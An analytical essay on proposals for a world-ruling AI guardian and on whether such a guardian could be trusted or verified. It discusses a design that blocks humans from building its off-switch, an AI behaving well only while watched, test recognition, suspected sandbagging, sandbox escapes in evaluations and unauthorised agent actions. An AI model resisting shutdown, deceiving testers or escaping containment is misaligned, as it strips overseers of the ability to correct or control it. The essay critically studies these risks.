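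Choice is not an absolute right on this view. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI Buddha would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth. A person who wanted to keep a small farm could lose to a superhuman mind that wanted the land. Goertzel concedes that nobody could easily guarantee that humans could go on living as they do now. The AI Buddha would therefore be a weak guardian, though it might be a wonderful thing to have in the universe. Its makers would choose the principle, preferably after consulting a broad group of people, and its power would have no end date.

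The AI Big Brother, which Goertzel also calls, more politely, a "Singularity Steward", would keep things stable. It would be significantly smarter than humans, at least in some ways, but would try to improve itself only if it faced an outside threat such as an alien invasion. It would search surveillance data for people plotting attacks or developing dangerous technologies. Goertzel suggests that it might eventually scan every human brain in real time and, in an extreme case, alter the brains of AI researchers determined to start a Singularity on their own. It is meant to restrict people only where they might endanger humanity's existence. He imagines they could otherwise live very well, perhaps in small city-states of like-minded residents, with no poverty and unlimited mathematics, music and art.

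The Steward would work slowly on Transcension technologies with selected human scientists. It could go ahead with a Transcension only if it and the vast majority of people agreed, so its rule could last forever if either remained cautious.

Goertzel had a "tentative preference" for the AI Buddha because the Steward conflicted with his values, though he thought the Buddha was even riskier. He wanted researchers to experiment with simple self-modifying AIs and explain the results to the public before anyone chose between the two. He thought people should then build the Buddha if the dangers of self-improving AI looked acceptable compared with other dangers, or the Steward if they looked too frightening.

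Goertzel preferred a version of the Steward that would draw on a "global brain", a network in which an AI collects the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combines them into deeper ones and sends these back for people to think about. This would give all of humanity a part in setting the guardian's aims. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, it would use the thoughts that people actually have. But by sending people ideas, the AI would also shape the opinions it collects from them, and Goertzel does not explain how anyone could tell whose ideas were guiding it. He leaves how to build it to a future well-funded, well-intentioned group.

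### The singleton

In 2006 Bostrom used the general term "singleton" for this kind of power, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The agency could be an AI, a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and it could allow great variety among the people and groups under it.

The Sysop and the Steward would both be singletons, but the term leaves most of the four points open. It specifies only that the agency may do whatever is necessary to stay supreme. A singleton's aims could come from voters, a tyrant or a programmer, and its rule would end only if it gave up power or failed to protect itself. Voters in a democratic world government could still replace the people in charge without ending the singleton, but they could not replace an AI that held the top position permanently.

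### The AI Nanny

Goertzel returned to the subject in 2011 with the AI Nanny, which develops the idea of the Steward and adds a deadline. Its general intelligence would be only somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is modest compared with the AI Buddha, but the gap might still be too large for humans to supervise it. The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance systems, both online and physical. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

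Its builders would give it an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Some of the goals are mandates, which it must carry out, and others are strong inhibitions, which hold it back:

1. A strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its general intelligence.
3. A mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
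4. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and practical shortages of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. A mandate to stop people from developing technologies that would keep it from achieving its other goals.
6. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
7. A mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

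Goertzel says that he chose the comparison to a nanny carefully. A nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. Under the third goal, however, the AI Nanny would give its power to a more intelligent AI, presumably one that people had learned to design under its protection, rather than leave people in charge. Even if the Nanny governed badly, no one would have the right to end its rule before the deadline.

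The fifth goal protects the Nanny as well as the public. A device for switching it off would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, so it would have a mandate to stop people from building one. The sixth gives people some protection from the Nanny, but only if a strong majority opposes what it does, and Goertzel does not say how large that majority must be. If 40% of people hated a policy and the rest did not mind, the Nanny could go ahead. The seventh requires the Nanny to listen to people but lets it decide whether to do what they say.

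| Design | What it may do | What it may not do | Who sets its aims | When its rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Block attacks and abuse everywhere | Interfere with other choices | Programmers supply moral principles, and the AI applies them | When the AI no longer thinks it useful |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Act where people's extrapolated wishes agree | Act on wishes too chaotic to extrapolate | Extrapolated humanity, by a method programmers choose first | When extrapolated humanity prefers something else |
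| AI Buddha | Promote happiness, growth and choice | Nothing is absolutely forbidden | Its makers, after wide consultation | No end |
| Singularity Steward | Watch everyone and block dangerous technology | Improve itself without an outside threat | Its makers, perhaps with a global brain | When it and the vast majority agree |
| AI Nanny | Watch everyone, block threats, end disease and scarcity | Change its goals or act against a strong majority | Its builders | Within 200 years |

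Goertzel's earlier essay helps explain why he came round to this design so reluctantly. In 2004 he wrote that the Steward might be the best option if researchers could not soon explain what repeated self-improvement would do to an AI. By 2011 he still knew of no such explanation and thought that other technologies were becoming more dangerous, so by his own test the option he disliked might be the best one. His temperament had also changed. He describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses and would like the Singularity "yesterday", and says that he would never have written such an article at 22, but at 44 he had largely accepted that the world would not conform to his ideals.

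He thought that people could build the Nanny in a couple of decades with a serious effort like the Manhattan Project. He expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write in. He conceded that an AI that copied the brain might be much harder to make into a nanny if its designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which developers train rather than program with a list of goals. These systems do not copy the brain, but they are closer to the case he found difficult.

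### Would the Nanny keep to its goals?

One objection is that the Nanny might tire of serving people and decide to become a dictator. Goertzel replies that "power corrupts" describes human psychology. A machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve its goals has no reason to adopt different goals, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing.

This is a good reply to the fear of a machine that becomes greedy, but it assumes that the machine can foresee the effects of changing itself. The pacifist knows what the pill does, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code might have to make a million changes without a disastrous mistake, and it could lose a goal by accident. Goertzel reduces this danger by forbidding rapid changes to the AI's intelligence. However, a machine that keeps its goals will also keep any that its builders got wrong.

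Another objection comes from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-seeking AI will try to acquire resources and avoid being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. Goertzel calls the paper an "instant classic" but says that its arguments are mainly evolutionary. He thinks they apply to an AI that competes with others of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors.

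Goertzel's reply misses an important part of the argument. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, explains that extra resources help with nearly any set of goals, and that an AI is more likely to achieve its goals if it continues to exist. Neither point depends on the AI having a competitor. A Nanny told to abolish disease can do more with more laboratories, and it can do nothing if people switch it off. Goertzel also builds self-protection into the design with the fifth goal. A guardian does have to protect itself from terrorists, but the same goal would protect it from people with a good reason to remove it.

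Goertzel considers imprecise goals the hardest problem. Words such as "scarcity" and "involuntary" have no exact definition, and the Nanny might come to interpret them in ways its builders never intended. The mandate to be open-minded is supposed to help, but he admits the Nanny could misinterpret that too. He advises people to get a feel for how it behaves before giving it too much power. This would catch some errors, but while a system has little power, people cannot observe what it would do with control of the world.

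Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky also worked, challenged the claim that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, a Nanny would gain people little time, because its developers would have to do most of the hard work first.

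The dispute is largely about which part of the work is hard. Goertzel thinks it is keeping an AI's goals intact while it makes itself radically more intelligent, and the Nanny mostly avoids that problem. In 2004, Yudkowsky called this part relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hardest part was giving an AI any goal at all that would not lead it to wipe out humanity when it pursued the goal with great power. The Nanny still faces that problem, and its sixth goal even requires it to work out what billions of people would oppose if they knew more, which is a small version of extrapolating their volition. Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument, unless the Nanny's limited intelligence makes its mistakes much less dangerous, which it probably wouldn't, given the Nanny's control of the world's robots.

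### The maverick nanny

Science fiction writers had long described benevolent aims going wrong. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots protect people so thoroughly that people have no freedom left. Goertzel thinks the robots go wrong because they value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. He thinks a better design could value both.

Later writers imagined cruder misreadings, and Loosemore (2014) collected several in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* to argue against them. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip, dopamine being a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Muehlhauser, in an FAQ for MIRI, suggested that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia for them. Yudkowsky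 described an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to Yudkowsky that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might know the difference perfectly well. Its training pictures would have included real smiles and frowns but no molecular smiley faces, so they would not have settled whether these counted. The AI would then pursue whatever its code actually rewarded. Programmers could tell it to satisfy them that the code was right, but it might find that rewiring their brains was the surest way to do this.

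Loosemore thinks such an AI is incoherent. To go ahead with the dopamine drip, it would have to ignore programmers who told it that it had made a mistake. Yet any intelligent system would know that its reasoning was fallible, because its information could be out of date, its probabilities wrong and its concepts vague. He uses the term "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" for the assumption that the AI would still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He predicts that an AI with this contradiction in its design would notice it and redesign itself to take far more context into account. He cites the roughly seven billion people alive at the time as evidence that such flexible minds are possible.

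Loosemore is right that a sensible AI would take a warning seriously if it might have got its facts wrong. But the AI in these stories may have its facts right. Suppose its goal really is to maximise pleasure, because that is what the programmers wrote. When they protest that they meant something else, it can believe them and still have no reason to care, because doing what they meant was never its goal. Loosemore needs to show that an intelligent system would correct its goals as well as its beliefs, and the system's awareness that it can make mistakes doesn't show that. His seven billion examples are not entirely reassuring either, since flexible human minds that understand context very well have often done terrible things to other people.

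Loosemore makes a better point when he asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains first. The answer depends on how the designers write the check. If the AI's goal is to end up with satisfied programmers, it can achieve that by changing them. Requiring it to get their permission before it does anything to them would prevent this, provided that the AI understands what permission is.

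Goertzel's design partly follows the safer pattern. The Nanny has to consider what people would oppose if they knew about an action in advance. Almost everyone would oppose the dopamine drip, which should rule it out even if they would be delighted once they were on it. Other misreadings are harder to exclude. A Nanny told to end scarcity could make people want less, and one told to abolish involuntary death could persuade them to die willingly. A majority would surely object to either plan if they knew all of it, but the Nanny has 200 years and could change people's minds in small steps, none of which a strong majority would have opposed at the time.

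## Would people have to trust the guardian blindly?

A guardian that slowly reshaped people's opinions would be hard to catch, and the people it had persuaded might not want to catch it. So anyone who supports putting an AI in charge is counting on it to behave well when nobody can tell whether it does. Critics call this blind trust, an objection that is easier to judge once we know what trust involves.

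### Relying on something and trusting it

Philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to belief, obligation and monitoring, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people, which involves depending on their good will, from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he did not keep his habits for their sake. Baier also imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, but they no longer trust the people around them to mean no harm. They rely instead on security guards to frighten poisoners away and on the owner's concern for profits, which can protect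 them even from people who bear them ill will.

As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. People usually trust someone with a particular thing and give them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has betrayed that trust, however kind his intentions, because nobody put him in charge of the decoration. Discretion also makes betrayal hard to detect. A surgeon or plumber who works carelessly, or even maliciously, can pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep the customer's trust and the chance to do more harm. An AI guardian would have far more discretion than any surgeon, since it would decide which technologies were too dangerous and what to do about them.

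The political scientist Russell Hardin had a less sentimental account of trust, which he called "encapsulated interest". In a 2002 definition reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he wrote that he trusts people when he thinks they value their relationship with him and so have their own reasons to consider his interests. For example, a shopkeeper who wants regular customers has a reason to treat them well. This account fits a guardian badly, because a guardian with its own robots and factories would not need people the way a shopkeeper needs customers.

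*Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell, 2004) reports that Hardin also held that trust does not apply when one person holds a gun to another's head. The gunman is so sure of the victim's interests that he has no need to trust her. A guardian could be almost as sure that people would obey it, but they would have no such assurance about the guardian. Its builders could try to address this by writing people's interests into its goals. If they succeeded, the guardian would look after people whether or not it needed them. But people would have to find out whether the builders had succeeded, and they could not infer this from the guardian's needs, as they can from a shopkeeper's.

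The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that people should worry less about increasing trust and more about placing it well. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentions the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, so they have to judge trustworthiness first. By this standard, a guardian's popularity would count for little, since a machine clever enough to run the world could probably make itself popular whether or not it deserved to be.

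According to Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it at all. He was objecting to a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI". He considers three accounts of trust:

- On the rational account, trust is a prediction about what someone will do, and motives do not matter.
- On the affective account, the trusted party must act out of good will towards the person who trusts it.
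- On the normative account, the trusted party must have a commitment to do what people expect, and they must be able to hold it responsible if it fails.

An AI can satisfy the rational account of trust, but Ryan argues that predicting what it will do, without any interest in its motives, is only reliance. He thinks an AI cannot satisfy the affective account because it feels nothing, or the normative account because it is not morally responsible for what it does. He also worries that calling machines trustworthy lets the companies behind them escape blame.

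Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and a guardian would need much more general abilities. His argument would apply to a guardian only if it lacked feelings and moral responsibility, which nobody can know in advance. Even if the argument did apply, the objection to a guardian would hardly change, because people would be relying on it blindly instead of trusting it blindly, and a mistake would do just as much harm. His concern about blame is more serious for a guardian. A carmaker can recall a faulty self-driving car and pay damages, but the builders of an AI Nanny with a 200-year term would have no power over it after the launch and would be dead for most of that term.

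### The blind trust argument

The objection can take the form of an argument:

1. A guardian must know more than the people it protects, so they cannot judge its decisions.
2. It must be stronger than they are, so they cannot remove it.
3. Trust that people can neither check nor withdraw is blind.
4. Therefore, people would have to trust a guardian blindly.

Even if people would have to trust the guardian blindly, it does not follow that they should do without one. Opponents must also argue that blind trust is too dangerous when so much is at stake. Someone who thought catastrophe was almost certain could agree that the trust would be blind and still want a guardian, just as a person on a burning roof may jump into a blanket held by strangers. Goertzel takes roughly this position, since he says the important question is whether the AI Nanny is better than the alternatives.

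### Could people judge its decisions?

Goertzel compares the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. He uses the comparison to explain why humans could not secretly build a rival AI, but it also suggests that they could not tell how well the Nanny was supervising them.

People can often judge a decision made by someone who knows more than they do. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could never find a number's two large prime factors can easily multiply them to confirm the answer. People can also judge results without understanding the methods. They would know whether the Nanny had cured malaria and whether they had enough to eat, and even chimps notice whether their keeper feeds them. The first premise is therefore too strong for much of the Nanny's work.

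The premise is much more plausible for a guardian's main job, which is to prevent disasters. Suppose the guardian closes a laboratory, explaining that the research there would have led to a plague, and no plague follows. People would see the same thing if the research had been harmless and the guardian had simply wanted it stopped. The guardian might have proof but could have a good reason to keep it secret, since a full explanation of the danger might also show people how to cause it. Szilard has this problem in Bostrom's story about nuclear weapons that are easy to make. The problem comes from secrecy, so it would arise even if the guardian were no smarter than its critics.

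Baier accepts that citizens who trust their intelligence services must remain ignorant of some things. But citizens can appoint a few people to inspect the secrets for them. This would work with a guardian only if the inspectors could understand what they saw and the guardian could not choose what to show them.

The public would depend even more on what others told them. Hardin argues in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people must decide whom to trust using what they know, which may differ greatly from an objective assessment of the risks. Most people would learn about the guardian's conduct second-hand, and much of that information would reach them over networks that the guardian watched or ran.

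### Could people remove it?

A guardian has to be stronger than any attacker, but not stronger than everyone together. An army can defeat any one citizen, yet governments can dismiss generals because a general needs soldiers who will follow orders.

In her Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) recalls Confucius telling a disciple that a government needs weapons, food and trust, and that a ruler who can't keep all three should give up trust last. She observes that weapons did not help the Taliban once their foot soldiers lost trust and deserted. The AI Nanny would control robots and robot factories, so it would have no foot soldiers who could desert. The second premise is therefore true of Goertzel's design, but not of every guardian. People could remove a guardian that depended on human staff by persuading the staff to stop work. But a terrorist group might also be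 able to remove it by bribing or threatening the staff.

Goertzel's whole answer to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw after the launch is "Oops", which is honest but concedes the objection. He is more relaxed about the opposite case, in which people learn how to make a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years and have to wait another 180 years to build it. He recommends patience, because they will be having a pretty good time if the Nanny is working well, but whether it is working well is the point in dispute. In both cases, people learn something important about the arrangement and cannot act on it.

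A guardian's faults can do much more harm when people are unable to act on them. Suppose, for illustration, that a guardian rules for 200 years and has a 1% chance each year of developing a serious fault. If people can notice and repair each fault within a year, they should expect about 2 bad years in total. If they cannot repair anything, a fault that appears in year 30 lasts for the remaining 170 years, and they should expect about 114 bad years, even though the guardian is equally reliable in both cases.

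People need much better evidence before making a decision they cannot reverse. They will try a new restaurant because a friend vaguely remembers liking it, since a mistake would spoil only one dinner. Few would agree to eat there every night for the rest of their lives on the same evidence.

### Is trust without checks always blind?

A defender of the guardian can reply with Baier's 1992 observation, quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, that people never know everything about those they trust and usually control them even less. Baier concluded that an all-knowing, all-powerful God could not trust anyone. A critic who demands full knowledge of the guardian and full control over it is asking for conditions that would make trust unnecessary.

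This reply shows that some ignorance is normal, but the critic can ask for less than complete knowledge. The more serious problem is with the third premise, because people can have good reasons for trust that they can no longer check or withdraw, if they could check it before committing themselves. A patient under general anaesthetic can't watch the surgeon or change her mind halfway through the operation, but her trust isn't blind if she looked into the surgeon's record beforehand. So the premise is false as stated, and the argument works only if nobody could get good evidence about a guardian before handing over power.

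But the critic can point out that the patient wakes up after a few hours, while a person born 60 years after the launch of an AI Nanny would never have had a chance to examine it. She would be living under her great-grandparents' judgement of the machine, with no way to revise that judgement, however good their evidence had seemed to them.

Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that, even without supporting evidence, people are entitled by default to trust someone to do what a norm in force requires, unless they have a particular reason for doubt. This seems right when a traveller asks a stranger for directions. A defender of the guardian might add that its mandates would be norms too. But a lack of reasons for doubt is reassuring only if such reasons would probably come to light. A traveller given wrong directions soon finds out, but people might never find out that the guardian had closed a harmless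 laboratory.

Infants trust their parents before they have any evidence, and they could hardly survive otherwise. Goertzel's talk of a nanny and of humanity growing up suggests that people might trust a guardian the same way. Baier points out that parents are also vulnerable to their children, whose power grows every year, while trust in God is total and God cannot be hurt. A guardian that nobody could harm or overrule would be closer to God than to a parent in this respect. A human nanny also works for parents who can dismiss her, but nobody would have that power over the AI Nanny.

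Other defenders put their hope in the machine's character. Cohen (2025), in *Maybe we Need to Learn how to Trust Machines that are Smarter*, suggests that an AI that has absorbed most of human thought might reach wiser conclusions than its creators and even be more moral. He sees no reason why this should not happen, but that is only a reason to keep an open mind. Human thought includes a great deal of cruelty as well as wisdom, and anyone deciding whether to put a particular AI in charge would need to know which it had learned.

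Sawicki, Śmiałek and Skowron (2024), in *Towards the Ultimate Programming Language*, argue that people can trust a benevolent program even if it makes mistakes, because it will sooner or later correct them. The argument assumes that the program is benevolent, which is what people would be trying to establish. It also works better for some mistakes than others. A well-meaning guardian that ran out of vaccine would notice and order more, but if it was wrong about what was good for people, it would see the results as a success. Sawicki and colleagues also say that people trust a program more when they can understand, control and correct it. People would lose much of that ability once a guardian took over.

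### The comparison with doctors

A guardian might seem like a doctor for the whole world. Most patients cannot read a scan or judge a surgeon's technique, yet they let surgeons operate on them, and few people would call this blind trust.

Patients have a lot of help, though. Examiners who understand medicine test doctors before licensing them. A patient can get a second opinion from another doctor who knows about as much as the first. If something goes wrong, a court can make the hospital hand over its records, listen to expert witnesses and award damages, and a regulator can stop the doctor from working. A patient who cannot judge or remove a doctor herself can therefore rely on other people to judge the doctor's decisions and on institutions with more power than the doctor to remove the doctor. Baier remarks that her own account is unrealistic because it treats trust as a relationship between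 two parties, when each person's trust depends on a network of others.

Patients also benefit from one another's experience. A surgeon may have operated on hundreds of people, and if she is incompetent, some patients suffer before others learn to avoid her. The first global guardian would have no earlier patients, and everyone would be in its care at once.

Many of the safeguards that help people trust doctors would be missing with a guardian. A court could not enforce a ruling against a guardian stronger than every government. A useful second opinion would have to come from something of similar ability, presumably another AI. If the same people had built both in the same way, the second might share the first one's errors, much as two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook might agree on the wrong treatment. Licensing would be the easiest safeguard to copy, because examiners could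 test the guardian before it took power. But that test would also have to make up for the missing safeguards, and patients would have little reason to trust a hospital that abolished complaints, second opinions and lawsuits because all its surgeons had once passed an exam.

Governments may be a closer comparison. In *Trust without knowledge?*, a reply to Hardin's article "Government without trust", Möllering (2013) accepts that trust in government may be overrated, but thinks it an exaggeration to call such trust impossible or unnecessary. People who distrust a democratic government can vote against it, sue it and campaign to replace it without settling that philosophical question first. Under a guardian they could not remove, they would have no such protection if their trust was mistaken.

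### Does good behaviour under supervision count?

The evidence has to come before the launch, so Goertzel is sensible to want a trial period. People could run the Nanny under close supervision for years and see whether it did anything wrong. But if it behaved well, that may be partly because it was being supervised.

Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him while the courts enforce the law, but they can learn little from even a spotless record about how he would behave if the law disappeared. Baier describes a wife who no longer shares her husband's aims but depends on him for money and could lose her children if she defied him. She will sensibly remain dutiful "until her power position alters". Baier thinks something is morally rotten in a relationship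 that the husband maintains by threats, so the example is hardly a criticism of the wife. But he would be foolish to treat her obedience as proof that they agree.

An AI whose aims conflicted with people's would have a similar reason to behave well while they could still switch it off, so it would look like a benevolent one. Handing over power would remove that reason, and the two might then behave differently.

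Baier suggests that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each party's knowing what the other relies on. This test helps explain what is wrong with relying on the off switch. If the builders rely on the AI's fear of being switched off and the AI learns this, it has a reason to find a way around the switch. If they rely on its concern for people, letting it know does no damage. The builders can use the test to decide which kind of relationship to want, but not to find out which kind they have.

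A good record would still be evidence of competence, and it would rule out an AI that was too careless, impatient or stupid to hide bad aims. Testers could also stage opportunities to misbehave, much as a labour inspector might pose as a job applicant. That works if the AI cannot tell that it is being tested, but testers could not easily make it believe that it controlled the world. Even a perfectly sincere AI might choose badly when it faced a decision that had never come up under supervision, such as whether to overrule an election to prevent a plague.

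Giving the guardian power gradually would help up to a point. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) reports that fighter pilots compared immature AI copilots to "children" who must earn their autonomy in small steps. An AI that did well at screening orders for synthetic DNA might go on to inspect laboratories, and people could take the job away if it did badly. Eventually, though, another step would make the AI too strong for people to take anything away, and its record of good conduct would come entirely from the time when they still could.

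### An illustration: what can passing tests show?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a good record should increase people's confidence. All the numbers below are assumptions.

Suppose that people start out 90% confident that an AI is benevolent. The odds in its favour are then 9 to 1. Each time it passes a test, they should multiply the odds by

(the chance that a benevolent AI would pass) ÷ (the chance that a non-benevolent AI would pass).

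Suppose people start out 90% confident that an AI is benevolent, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a benevolent AI always passes their tests, and a non-benevolent one passes each test 95% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. Passing ten independent tests multiplies them by about 1.67, to about 15 to 1, which raises confidence to only about 94%.

If a non-benevolent AI would pass each test only half the time, each pass doubles the odds that the AI is benevolent. Ten passes multiply those odds by 1,024, to 9,216 to 1, which puts confidence above 99.9%. The AI has passed ten tests in both cases, but these tests are much better at distinguishing a benevolent AI from a non-benevolent one.

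| Chance that a non-benevolent AI passes each test | Confidence after ten passes | Passes needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | No number is enough |
| 95% | 94% | 92 |
| 80% | 99% | 22 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 7 |

A test that every AI would pass gives no evidence of benevolence, however often people repeat it. For example, the absence of a plague after the guardian closes a laboratory is not evidence if there would have been no plague anyway. The strength of the evidence also depends on the assumption that a benevolent AI always passes. If a benevolent AI passed only 95% of the time, the same rate as an AI that isn't benevolent, ten passes would leave confidence at its starting level of 90%.

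These calculations also assume, probably too generously, that the tests are independent, so that a non-benevolent AI that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the AI is non-benevolent but clumsy, which means it passes each test half the time, and a 5% chance that it is non-benevolent and skilful, which means it always passes. A non-benevolent AI would then have a 75% chance of passing the first test. Someone who applied that figure to ten tests, treating them as independent, would end up 99.4% confident that an AI that passed them all was benevolent.

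After ten passes, confidence that the guardian is benevolent should be about 94.7%. The passes almost rule out a clumsy villain, which would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing every test, but they do nothing to rule out a skilful one. More tests of the same kind could never raise confidence above 94.7%, because a skilful villain would pass those too. People would need a test that it could fail, perhaps one that examined how the AI chose its actions as well as what it did.

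## Can anyone yet verify that an AI is benevolent?

Nobody can yet verify that an AI is benevolent, though developers now test their systems in ways that were impossible when Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny. They can observe how a system behaves in tests and in use, and they have begun to examine what happens inside it while it chooses an action. Good behavior does not prove a good motive, since an employer may treat his staff well only because he fears the courts.

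Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and GPT models and do much of the testing themselves.

### Conduct in tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

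However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised the tests, and the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this recognition caused some of the improvement.

Anthropic's main test is an automated audit that puts a model through simulated scenarios and looks for bad conduct. The audit of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, used roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits people had set. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents,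 but it acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that an AI's aims or conduct depart from what its developers intended. The outside evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, does not confirm this rating, because METR studied how much the model might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

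Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If an AI passed 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from the situations it will face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a guardian that made a million decisions a day would make 1,500 bad ones. A random sample would also be very unlikely to include the situations that matter most for a guardian, such as a chance to make its own power permanent.

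Developers can look for serious failures more directly by giving a model a strong reason to misbehave. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes such a test, which Anthropic ran in November 2026. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain the AI. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 left it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, released two months earlier, and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

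That is rapid progress on behaviour that anyone would want to rule out in a guardian. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

### When an AI recognises the test

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic uses tools that read the model's internal activity. Forum user cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) explains the method. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript from the audit, and a second AI scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts,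 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Readers can't tell whether it makes the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A model that always did so could recognise every test and the results would still be informative.

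Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, but never in the 43% where awareness of the test affects its choices. Its rate in the other 57% is then about 1.8%. If that is also the rate in real use, the model misbehaves almost twice as often as the audit suggests, which is a modest error. But the model might recognise exactly the scenarios with the greatest temptations, because those are the most contrived. The remaining 57% would then be mostly dull tasks, and people could learn almost nothing from them about how the model would handle a serious temptation.

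Tests of ability have the same weakness. Outside experts disagreed about the biological knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. One group found large improvements over the previous model, another found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought it was weak at devising threats. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. This is a guess, and the groups may have measured different things. If he is right, people who gave an AI guardian power gradually could not be sure at any step how capable it already was.

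### Conduct in use

The obvious remedy is to watch what AI systems do in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) compares tests with real use for models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. The company's experiments suggest that a model's idea of what the test is for helps explain the gap. For example, a model might take a warning in an artificial task to be part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

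So recognising a test does not always make an AI behave better, and a model that suspects it is being tested may be safer in practice than its scores suggest. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, which is good evidence that the tests are useful for comparing models. However, that evidence concerns warnings in ordinary work, where an AI with hidden aims would gain little by ignoring them.

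However, AI agents took unauthorised actions in several incidents in 2026, some of them during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic was running. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying conduct before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

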